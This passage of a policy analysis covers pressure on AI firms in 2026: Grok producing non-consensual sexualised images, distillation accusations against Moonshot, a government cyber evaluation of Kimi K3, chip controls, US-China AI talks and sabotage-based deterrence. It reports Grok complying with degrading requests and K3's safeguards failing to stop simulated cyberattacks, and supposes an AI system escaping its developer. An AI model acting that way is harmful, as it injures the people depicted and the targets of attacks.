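Regulators also have to find out whether the fix works. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had told it that they would use the images to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, it produced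 sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate came from a change at the company or from chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

X had stopped the public flood of images, but its fix was incomplete. Malaysia lifted its block before the second round of tests began. None of the testers was in Malaysia, so their results don't show that X misled the regulator there. But they suggest that a regulator should test a repaired product itself before giving up its leverage.

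### How US officials reacted

The State Department took X's side. Sarah Rogers, its undersecretary for public diplomacy, accused the British government of "contemplating a Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. On January 13 Rogers said that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X* cites a *Telegraph* report that the options under consideration included barring British officials from travelling to the United States.

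A warning like this lowers p, because Britain would suffer more for carrying out its threat. Rogers also cast doubt on Britain's assurance by arguing that other tools could make similar images, so Britain must be singling out X to suppress political views it disliked. If X had believed that, it would have expected Britain to punish it whatever it did about Grok. But X announced its main changes the next day. X was also under pressure at home from US states, which don't answer to the State Department. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on January 16 to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent.

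Ofcom had less legal power than the threat of a ban suggested. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service, because the law mostly covers content that users share with one another or find through a search. It added that the bar for blocking a site was high. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still restricted the standalone service, and Ofcom reported in October that the company had blocked images of real people in revealing clothing there. The company had since also stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools.

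By then Ofcom had been investigating X for nine months and had made no findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that the regulator set aside the part about protecting children after X closed a gap in its age checks, but reserved the right to return to it. Setting aside one complaint while pursuing another gives a company a reason to fix problems one at a time, which is close to Pauly's advice to tie each penalty to a single demand.

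### The accusations against Moonshot

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, probably for training. Stan notes that the United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. NDTV reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill US models on a large scale and switching between access methods to avoid detection.

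Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3 improved because of original changes to the model's architecture. That claim doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can copy some of a rival's abilities and also make original improvements. In February, Anthropic had said that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and that hundreds of fraudulent accounts had targeted abilities such as reasoning and coding. Neither company's statement shows how much of K3's performance came from distillation.

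Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that companies carrying out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" could face financial sanctions. They could also be added to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts access to US technology. The United States had used the list against the telecoms company Huawei from 2019. On July 27 China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and said the threats had no factual or legal basis. It warned of "all necessary measures" in response to any action that caused substantive harm to Chinese interests.

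The threat might deter other developers, but it gave Moonshot little guidance. Bessent didn't say in his statement how an accused company could clear itself or avoid the penalty.

### What the safety evaluation found

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, were testing K3 at the same time and published their joint results on July 23, a week after the release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't establish how safe the model is in general.

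In one test, models tried to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code inside Chrome. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

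K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this, so they offered little protection against misuse. K3 was less capable at cyberattacks than the leading US models. The institutes tested the closed US models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them switched on.

The US government could have demanded that Moonshot address this weakness, for instance by delaying the release of the weights until it had improved the safeguards. Instead, the public threats concerned chips and copying. Bessent said that the government supported open-source AI as long as it did not take American intellectual property. Safety may have been part of the motive, since American officials describe distillation as a threat to national security, but Moonshot could not have ended the dispute by making K3 safer.

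### Sanctions in October and China's reply

That autumn, the US government imposed sanctions over a different complaint. On October 19 it sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology, according to the law firm Steptoe's weekly *Sanctions Update* (2026). It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which it had used only once before and never against Chinese entities. The sanctions punished the alleged theft, and may also have made Bessent's earlier threat to other developers more believable, since the government had now acted on a similar complaint.

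China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations. A week later it published draft rules that would let it investigate foreign entities for infringing Chinese trade secrets, then bar them from investing in or trading with China and keep their staff out of the country. The ministry could act against a "real threat" to China's interests before any harm had occurred. Steptoe notes that the US law has no equivalent provision.

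The draft offers some assurance, since the ministry could modify or lift its measures if the foreign entity stopped the infringement or compensated the victim. Chinese companies with a genuine need to deal with that entity could also get exemptions. These provisions give a target more guidance than Bessent's statement did. But Steptoe warns that officials would have wide discretion over which infringements threaten the national interest, so a company might still doubt that compliance would protect it.

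China was also restricting exports of its own technology. On October 16 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including some in AI, to China's list of prohibited or restricted exports. They immediately required companies to register before exporting, so that companies could not rush shipments out before the rule was final. By the end of October each government was threatening the other's companies over stolen secrets and limiting what those companies could obtain, only weeks after the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

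### Cutting off overseas computing

In November the United States moved beyond threats and restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips abroad. It had required licences for sending Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 aims to close this route. It requires a licence to provide China-based companies with large amounts of computing from advanced US chips in data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 H100s, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times and based on people familiar with the developers. Operators already providing such services have 90 days to obtain licences.

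Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, explains that the rule also depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, and provides for checks on ownership and control. Otherwise a Chinese developer could rent through a foreign subsidiary. A separate part of the package requires licences for shipping certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some US companies. Nvidia reportedly went further than required and told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Asian countries.

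The rule appears to have had an effect almost immediately. The technology publication The Information reported that, after the US government announced the restrictions, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has not confirmed this.

The rule is denial because its effect doesn't depend on any decision by Moonshot. That makes it more reliable than Bessent's threat, which depends on Moonshot believing in US resolve. But if Moonshot loses the computing whether or not it stops distilling or improves its safeguards, then p and q are equal and the loss gives it no reason to do either. The US government could create a reason by offering licences in return for a change in behaviour. Under the rule's reported terms, however, the checks cover who controls the customer, not how safe the customer's models are.

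### How AI companies block distillation

American developers have also been trying to block rivals' access to their models. Because distilling Claude takes so many questions, Anthropic can look for the accounts that send them and close those accounts. In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI has also reported efforts to disrupt distillation.

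Blocking has some advantages over sanctions. A company can block a customer without a government's help and without having to prove an accusation to the rival or the public. If it blocks an innocent customer, it loses some revenue but doesn't start a trade dispute. But blocking protects only that company's models. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because getting data from Anthropic and OpenAI was becoming harder. That claim, if true, is also hard to reconcile with Moonshot's account of how it makes progress.

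Suppose four companies have models worth copying, and each has an 80% chance of detecting and stopping a distillation campaign. If their chances are independent, the probability that all four stop it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A rival that tries all four therefore has about a 59% chance of succeeding with at least one. It would still pay for its failed attempts, and it might only manage to copy a weaker model. So if only a few companies block distillation, they may slow it without ending it.

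### How much the pressure has slowed Chinese developers

The clearest reported effects are delays. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it probably explains little of the original delay.

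Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to one source, it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to about mid-2027. A 12-month interval would mean two major releases in the two years after K3 instead of four.

Reuters' sources spoke anonymously, and a developer that is running late has reasons to blame someone else. Losing all overseas computing is also the worst case. Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent computing in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, although one source said the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Smaller releases have continued. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October at a price a third lower than K3's. In late November Z.AI released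 GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs like models with two to three trillion.

The two forms of denial may also work against each other. Distillation saves computing because a developer can learn from the answers of a model that someone else paid to train. If the US government makes computing scarcer, each successful distillation campaign becomes more valuable to Moonshot, which then has a stronger reason to evade the blocking. Together, the two could still cause a large delay, but American companies would have to keep improving their detection to maintain it.

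A delay is useful for safety if somebody uses the time. It could give software companies several more months to repair vulnerabilities before a more capable open-weight model appears, or give the two governments time to agree on testing. It doesn't affect K3, whose weights anyone can already download, or make K4 safer when released.

### What the research on sanctions adds

The best-known count of how often economic sanctions work comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Their 1990 edition classed 40 of 115 cases since the First World War as successes, about one in three. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. A case could therefore qualify with a 3 on each scale, where the sender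 got part of what it wanted and sanctions helped but weren't decisive.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4% of all the cases. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation was more credible. Pape concluded that force had settled 18 of the 40 cases and that there was no evidence the target had conceded in another eight. Six were not economic sanctions by Pape's definition, and three were too unclear to judge.

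Most of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve a major political goal without military force. Elliott replied in 1998 that sanctions often work alongside other measures, and that a useful contribution should count even if it isn't enough alone. Pape's answer is the one a government needs when choosing between sanctions and war, but a government deciding whether to add sanctions to diplomacy needs something closer to the original count. Both counts also have the selection problem that affects the record of military threats.

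Whether the Grok case counts as a success depends on the standard. If these studies covered pressure on companies, it would probably count under the original scoring, since X met much of the demand and the blocks plausibly helped. Success is doubtful under Pape's rules, because public outrage and the investigations in X's own country could also explain the change. The July threat against Moonshot doesn't count under either standard, because no concession is known.

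The American measures against Chinese developers also fit poorly into Pape's definition of sanctions. Pape separates sanctions from trade disputes, which are about economic terms, and from economic warfare, which tries to weaken a rival's military potential. The complaint about stolen technology resembles a trade dispute, and the November rule is closer to economic warfare. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* does include attempts to weaken a rival's military potential, and counts nine of 29 as successes (31%). Attempts to win a modest policy change succeeded more often, in 22 of 43 cases (51%). That difference is at least consistent with the two disputes of 2026, since removing one chatbot feature is a much smaller concession than falling behind in AI.

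Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) offers another reason why X gave way more easily. Drezner found that governments are more willing to sanction rivals than allies, but that allies concede more. A state that expects further conflict worries that any concession will strengthen its opponent and invite new demands. Allies expect fewer disputes, so they have less to lose by conceding. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea abandoned a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States pressured it.

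Suppose any target would lose 10 by complying with a demand and expects to lose 25 by refusing. An ally that expects compliance to lead to a further loss of 5 in later disputes would lose 15 in total, so it complies. A rival that expects a further loss of 30 would lose 40 in total, so it refuses, despite facing the same demand and threat. To make the rival comply, the sender would have to raise the expected loss from refusing above 40 or persuade the rival that further demands won't follow.

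China's response to the pressure on its developers fits this pattern. Its government treated an accusation against one company as an attack on the country, and responded to sanctions on five entities with a draft law. X, by contrast, could satisfy Indonesia and Malaysia without the US government conceding anything. But the cases differ in too many other ways to count as a test of Drezner's theory. Grok's critics asked for a change that X could make within days and outsiders could partly verify, and several of the critics were American.

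Drezner's finding helps explain why the US government would choose denial against a rival, since denial works even if the rival concedes nothing. If the government also wanted safer models, it would need to give Moonshot something to gain by agreeing to its terms. Suppose overseas computing is worth 50 to Moonshot, and it would cost 10 to let outside evaluators test K4 and to fix what they found before publishing the weights. If Moonshot is certain to lose the computing either way, it gains nothing by agreeing. If agreeing gave it a 40% chance of a licence, q would fall from 1 to 0.6, and the expected gain of 20 would exceed the cost. The Chinese government might still object to foreign testing, which could raise Moonshot's cost above 20. The US government would also have to make the offer before Moonshot published K4's weights.

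## Linkage: tying AI safety to trade and diplomacy

A government that wants a rival to change its AI programme may have little to offer or threaten on AI itself. It can then bargain over another issue the rival cares about, such as tariffs, minerals or the status of Taiwan. Arthur Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) defines linkage as making a state's actions on one issue depend on another state's behaviour on a different issue. Two presidents who announce an AI dialogue and a coal sale on the same day have linked the two deals only if one would have failed without the other.

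Stein distinguishes coerced, threat-induced and mutual linkage. In coerced linkage, a state's response to another's action would serve its own interests anyway, so it doesn't need to make a threat. If China used an AI system to break into foreign networks, other governments might stop buying Chinese telecoms equipment to protect themselves, and China would have to count those lost sales as a cost of using the system. In threat-induced linkage, the response would also hurt the state that carries it out. China loses export revenue when it withholds minerals over US chip limits, so it has to convince the US government that it isn't bluffing. In mutual linkage, each state gives up something on one issue to gain more on another.

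### How adding an issue can make or break a deal

Suppose the United States wants outside evaluators to test China's most capable open-weight models before release, and China wants to rent more advanced American chips. Allowing the rentals would have downsides for the United States, including the added danger from whatever Chinese developers train on the chips. The two governments could also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would help both a little.

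| Deal | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | +30 | −10 |
| Chips alone | −15 | +25 |
| Testing and chips | +15 | +15 |
| Incident channel alone | +5 | +5 |
| Incident channel and chips | −10 | +30 |

China would refuse a deal only on testing, and the United States would refuse a deal only on providing chips. If they settle the two issues together, each gains 15.

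Both governments would accept the incident channel without linking it to other issues. If China demanded chips in exchange for the channel, the United States would lose 10 overall and refuse, so neither side would get the channel. China might make the package acceptable by adding something worth more than 10 to the United States, such as a reliable supply of minerals. But each added issue gives more agencies and companies a reason to object.

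These figures assume that both sides keep their promises. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) shows that linkage can help with that too. It uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better over time if neither cheats. Suppose a state would gain 20 by cheating on an AI agreement and lose 15 in later cooperation, so it would cheat. By cheating on a trade agreement, it would gain 10 and lose 40. If cheating on either agreement ended both, the state could gain at most 30 and would lose 55, so it would keep both.

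Linking the agreements can also undermine cooperation on trade. If future trade cooperation were worth only 12, the trade agreement would survive alone, since cheating on it gains 10. It would collapse if tied to the AI agreement, because cheating on both would gain 30 and forfeit future cooperation worth 27. Lohmann also identifies conditions under which governments do better to separate domestic issues from international ones.

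Linkage can also make a rival less confident that complying will end the penalties. South Africa's leaders faced sanctions over both nuclear weapons and apartheid, so they had less assurance that giving up the weapons would bring relief. Similarly, a government that uses tariffs to demand safer AI may have commercial reasons to keep the tariffs even if its rival complies.

Governments don't always link issues when they could. President Nixon won limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. He had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, but refused to link security and textiles in dealing with either.

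### Chips, minerals and an earlier AI pledge

The United States and China had linked chips to minerals before 2026. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider US limits on chips. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In 2025 it added controls on rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial and military uses. Those controls helped make the US government back down in that year's trade war.

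The two presidents settled part of that dispute in South Korea in October 2025. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Treasury Secretary Bessent said this was "in return for" China suspending its newest rare-earth licensing rules, making the exchange a clear case of mutual linkage. But NDTV's *Mismatch In US, China Statements After Xi-Trump Summit* reports that the White House also announced the effective removal of older Chinese controls, which China's statement did not mention.

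Before 2026, the main US-Chinese pledge on AI safety was not publicly tied to a trade concession. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Xi criticised US export controls at the same meeting, and Biden's team was urging the incoming administration to keep them. China made the pledge without getting the controls lifted, although it gave up little by agreeing to a principle that nobody would verify.

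### From the Beijing summit to the July threats

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had drawn attention to what AI could do in cyberattacks. During the summit, Bessent announced a plan for the two countries to set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

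The dialogue had not begun when US officials accused Moonshot of distillation in July and threatened sanctions. In Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026), Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could stop both the AI talks and the leaders' September meeting, depending on how many companies the United States punished and how. China was also considering whether to restrict foreign users' access to its own models. It threatened countermeasures, but the talks went ahead. Cancelling them would have made cooperation on safety depend on how the United States treated Chinese companies.

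Each side also had reasons to think the other needed the talks more. In May, Bessent had said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) argued that the US government wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each government believes the other needs the talks more, each will expect the other to make the concessions, and they may fail to reach an agreement that would help both.

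### What the September talks produced

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent describes an agreement to create a formal dialogue and an "incident line". The US side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent also wanted protocols so that both sides could agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers outside government. The same meeting covered the trade truce, so the same negotiators handled both issues from the start.

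Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the White House on September 24, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", in the wording of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The remark is easy to read as a criticism of the chip controls.

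Both governments then published written results. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), covers this in three sentences, sets no limits on models and doesn't mention chips. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

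The US and Chinese accounts differed on some points. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China kept using "AI" and that its Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the US wording. The name matters little, but the episode shows one government can announce an agreement the other has not confirmed. The White House also said work would continue on restoring rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", but rare earths were not on China's list.

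At the summit, the two governments extended the trade truce to January 10 and made progress on lowering tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Neither government said the AI dialogue depended on these terms. Trump ruled out a larger AI bargain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and, since it was ahead, did not want to open up its AI work to China.

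### The differing accounts of Shenzhen

On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas computing. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions violated understandings between Trump and Xi. The two presidents still met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. On AI, it reports only Xi's statement that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military AI, the incident channel or the round of talks due that month.

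According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the US government had not published its own account by the next day, so the evidence for a military agreement is Bessent's description of a conversation.

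China may well accept the principle of keeping humans in charge of military AI, which is close to its 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. But that could mean humans approve every strike, or only choose the general targets in advance. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

China's next move was conciliatory. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to expire on November 27, and it could have retaliated over the chip rule by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, on November 24 it extended the suspension to January 10. The chip rule mattered to China because rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of the country's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to an earlier estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington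 think tank.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg (in a report carried by The Straits Times) that China was "compartmentalising" the chip dispute to protect the truce, while keeping the option to escalate if the United States went further. A major Communist Party leadership congress due in 2027 also gave Xi a domestic reason for patience. The extension was also short, so China could make the link again within weeks.

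### Does China use safety talks to get chips?

Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, argues that China uses safety talks to win access to chips. Events in September partly support this. Xi asked for looser chip controls the same week the two governments created the AI dialogue, and Chinese officials treat the controls as a breach of the wider relationship.

Asking for chips during a summit doesn't show that China made safety cooperation conditional on getting them. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel with no known chip concession, and it did not publicly withdraw when the United States tightened its controls in November. If China's goal was to get chips, it had not succeeded by the end of that month.

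The talks could also influence US policy less directly, if officials delay restrictions to avoid spoiling a meeting. Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities in October, after Xi's visit. That timing fits such a delay, although officials may have needed the time to prepare the case. The November rule is evidence against such delays, because the US government issued it just before a summit.

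If the US government accepted linkage in principle, China could ask for concessions on Taiwan as well as chips. Trump had called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September the White House was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Xi wanted the United States to say that it opposed Taiwanese independence. According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen only that the United States did not support it. No published AI commitment depended on the arms sales or the wording on independence.

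### Does the United States use safety to hold China back?

Chinese officials make the opposite accusation. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Amodei called for both chip restrictions and a worldwide slowdown. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said that a fair relationship meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Pakistan, a founding member of China's new international AI organisation, has made a similar complaint. Roytburg reports that it told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others.

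American officials say openly that they want to keep the US lead in AI. Bessent called this "of utmost importance" in May while describing the talks on guardrails. The overseas computing rule applies to Chinese developers regardless of how safe their models are.

The evidence that safety is a pretext is weaker. Trump has resisted AI regulation and speaks openly about beating China, so he has little need for a pretext. The July accusations against Moonshot were mostly about chips and copying. The notification proposal would not slow Chinese development, since each government would only be expected to warn the other when something goes wrong. Chinese officials have more reason to suspect Amodei's call for chip limits, because those limits would also help Anthropic.

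### Should safety talks stay separate from trade?

Others argue for keeping AI safety separate from trade. An incident channel is most useful when relations are bad, which is also when a channel tied to trade is most likely to close. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by ABC News, thought that the presidents didn't need a formal agreement in September and could start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. That would not require a concession on trade.

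Separating AI safety from trade and diplomacy could also make governments more honest. Suppose an AI system escapes from a Chinese developer, and warning the United States would help contain the damage, a benefit to China of 15 units. If the only harm to China from the warning is 5 units of embarrassment, it gives the warning. But if there is also a 30% chance that US officials will use the admission to justify new chip limits that do 40 units of harm, the expected harm rises by 12 units to a total of 17, and China stays silent. A notification system can work only if each government believes that the other won't punish it for reporting.

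The events of 2026 offer limited support for this view. The plan for an AI dialogue survived the July threats and led to a first meeting in September. As of late November, the mineral truce had also survived the new chip rule. But the AI commitments required so little of both governments that neither had much to gain by breaking them off. It is unclear whether a demanding agreement on testing or limits would have survived the same disputes.

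One government also can't keep the issues separate if the other links them. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States and suspended talks on climate change. And strict separation gives up the possible gains from an exchange. In the earlier example, China would refuse testing unless it got something in return, and it wanted chips.

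The two governments might avoid some of these problems by leaving the incident channel out of any bargain, since both gain from it, and negotiating separately over an exchange of computing for tests. Rented computing would suit that exchange better than exported chips, because a buyer keeps the chips after a deal breaks down. The US government could license computing for three months at a time and renew the licences only if China had allowed the agreed tests. A Chinese developer would still keep any model it trained before a licence ran out, but the United States would not have to trust China for years in advance. China could stop the tests if the licences stopped.

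## Escalation: threats of sabotage and military strikes

If economic pressure and bargaining fail, a state can threaten or attack a rival's AI programme. Two nuclear powers have strong reasons to avoid this, since the fighting could spread far beyond AI. The argument that they might do it anyway starts from a general explanation of why states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

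### Why a state might attack early

Robert Powell, a political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that states may fight when power is about to shift quickly from one to the other. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. The declining state can foresee this and may launch what political scientists call a preventive attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

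Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year for the next ten years, and one of them, the leader, is about to build a very powerful AI system. If the other state attacks now, it has a 50% chance of winning and taking all 1,000, and it loses 200 by fighting, so attacking is worth 300. If it waits a year, the AI will cut its chance of winning to 10%. A war over the remaining 900 would then be worth -110, so it couldn't credibly threaten one and the leader could keep everything. Even if the leader gave it the whole 100 in the first year, the other state would do better by attacking now. Both would prefer to share equally for ten years, which would give each of them 500, but nothing would force the leader to keep sharing after the first year.

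The result depends on how far power shifts. If the AI would cut the chance of winning only to 45%, a war in the second year would still be worth 205, and the leader would have to concede at least that much to prevent that war. Added to the 100 from the first year, this means waiting could bring 305, so the two states could stay at peace.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied this reasoning to AI. It describes two dangers in a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of the system, which could then threaten everyone, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate other states. A government that fears either outcome has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

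*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would hold back from such a bid because it knew its rivals would disable the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

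A state could respond to a rival in escalating steps. It would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage of the rival's training runs, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to back down, and each step makes the next threat more believable.

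Hendrycks and colleagues think states will end up in MAIM by default, because large AI projects are already vulnerable. They want governments to make it more stable by discussing which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and developing ways to inspect one another's computing.

### Three claims and two conclusions

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage, although the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

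Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that threats and acts of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. This estimate is the product of three probabilities. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay US development by at least six months. If China carries out such attacks, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

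The same numbers imply a 42% chance that China seriously damages US development, and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to yield. The argument can fail because China never becomes worried enough to attack, in which case the United States continues development, or because the United States refuses to yield after an attack, in which case the two countries could be at war. The probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and the claims behind them affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

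Delaney separates this forecast from the recommendation that people try to bring about a slow, joint approach to superintelligence under the threat of sabotage, which Delaney considers the safest path available. Someone could accept the forecast but reject the recommendation. Whether to accept the recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States.

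The two positions lead to opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM would build data centres in remote places and leave them somewhat exposed to foreign spies, so that a rival could see what was happening and stop it without killing many people. Opponents would protect the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Both sides could support research on verification.

### Would China expect to be dominated?

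A very capable American system would frighten China into an attack only if it put the United States far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China was only about six months behind in 2025, could probably steal an American model, and might protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against any attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that the military advantage of being first is easy to overstate, because armed forces adapt in ways that would limit what even a perfect intelligence could achieve.

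Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems carry out AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". If this made research ten times faster, a country that got there six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before the rival could start.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND expects superintelligence to emerge more slowly, through many small steps, and to reach some fields years before others. One reason is that discoveries still need testing and products still need manufacturing. On that view, no single moment would give one country absolute dominance.

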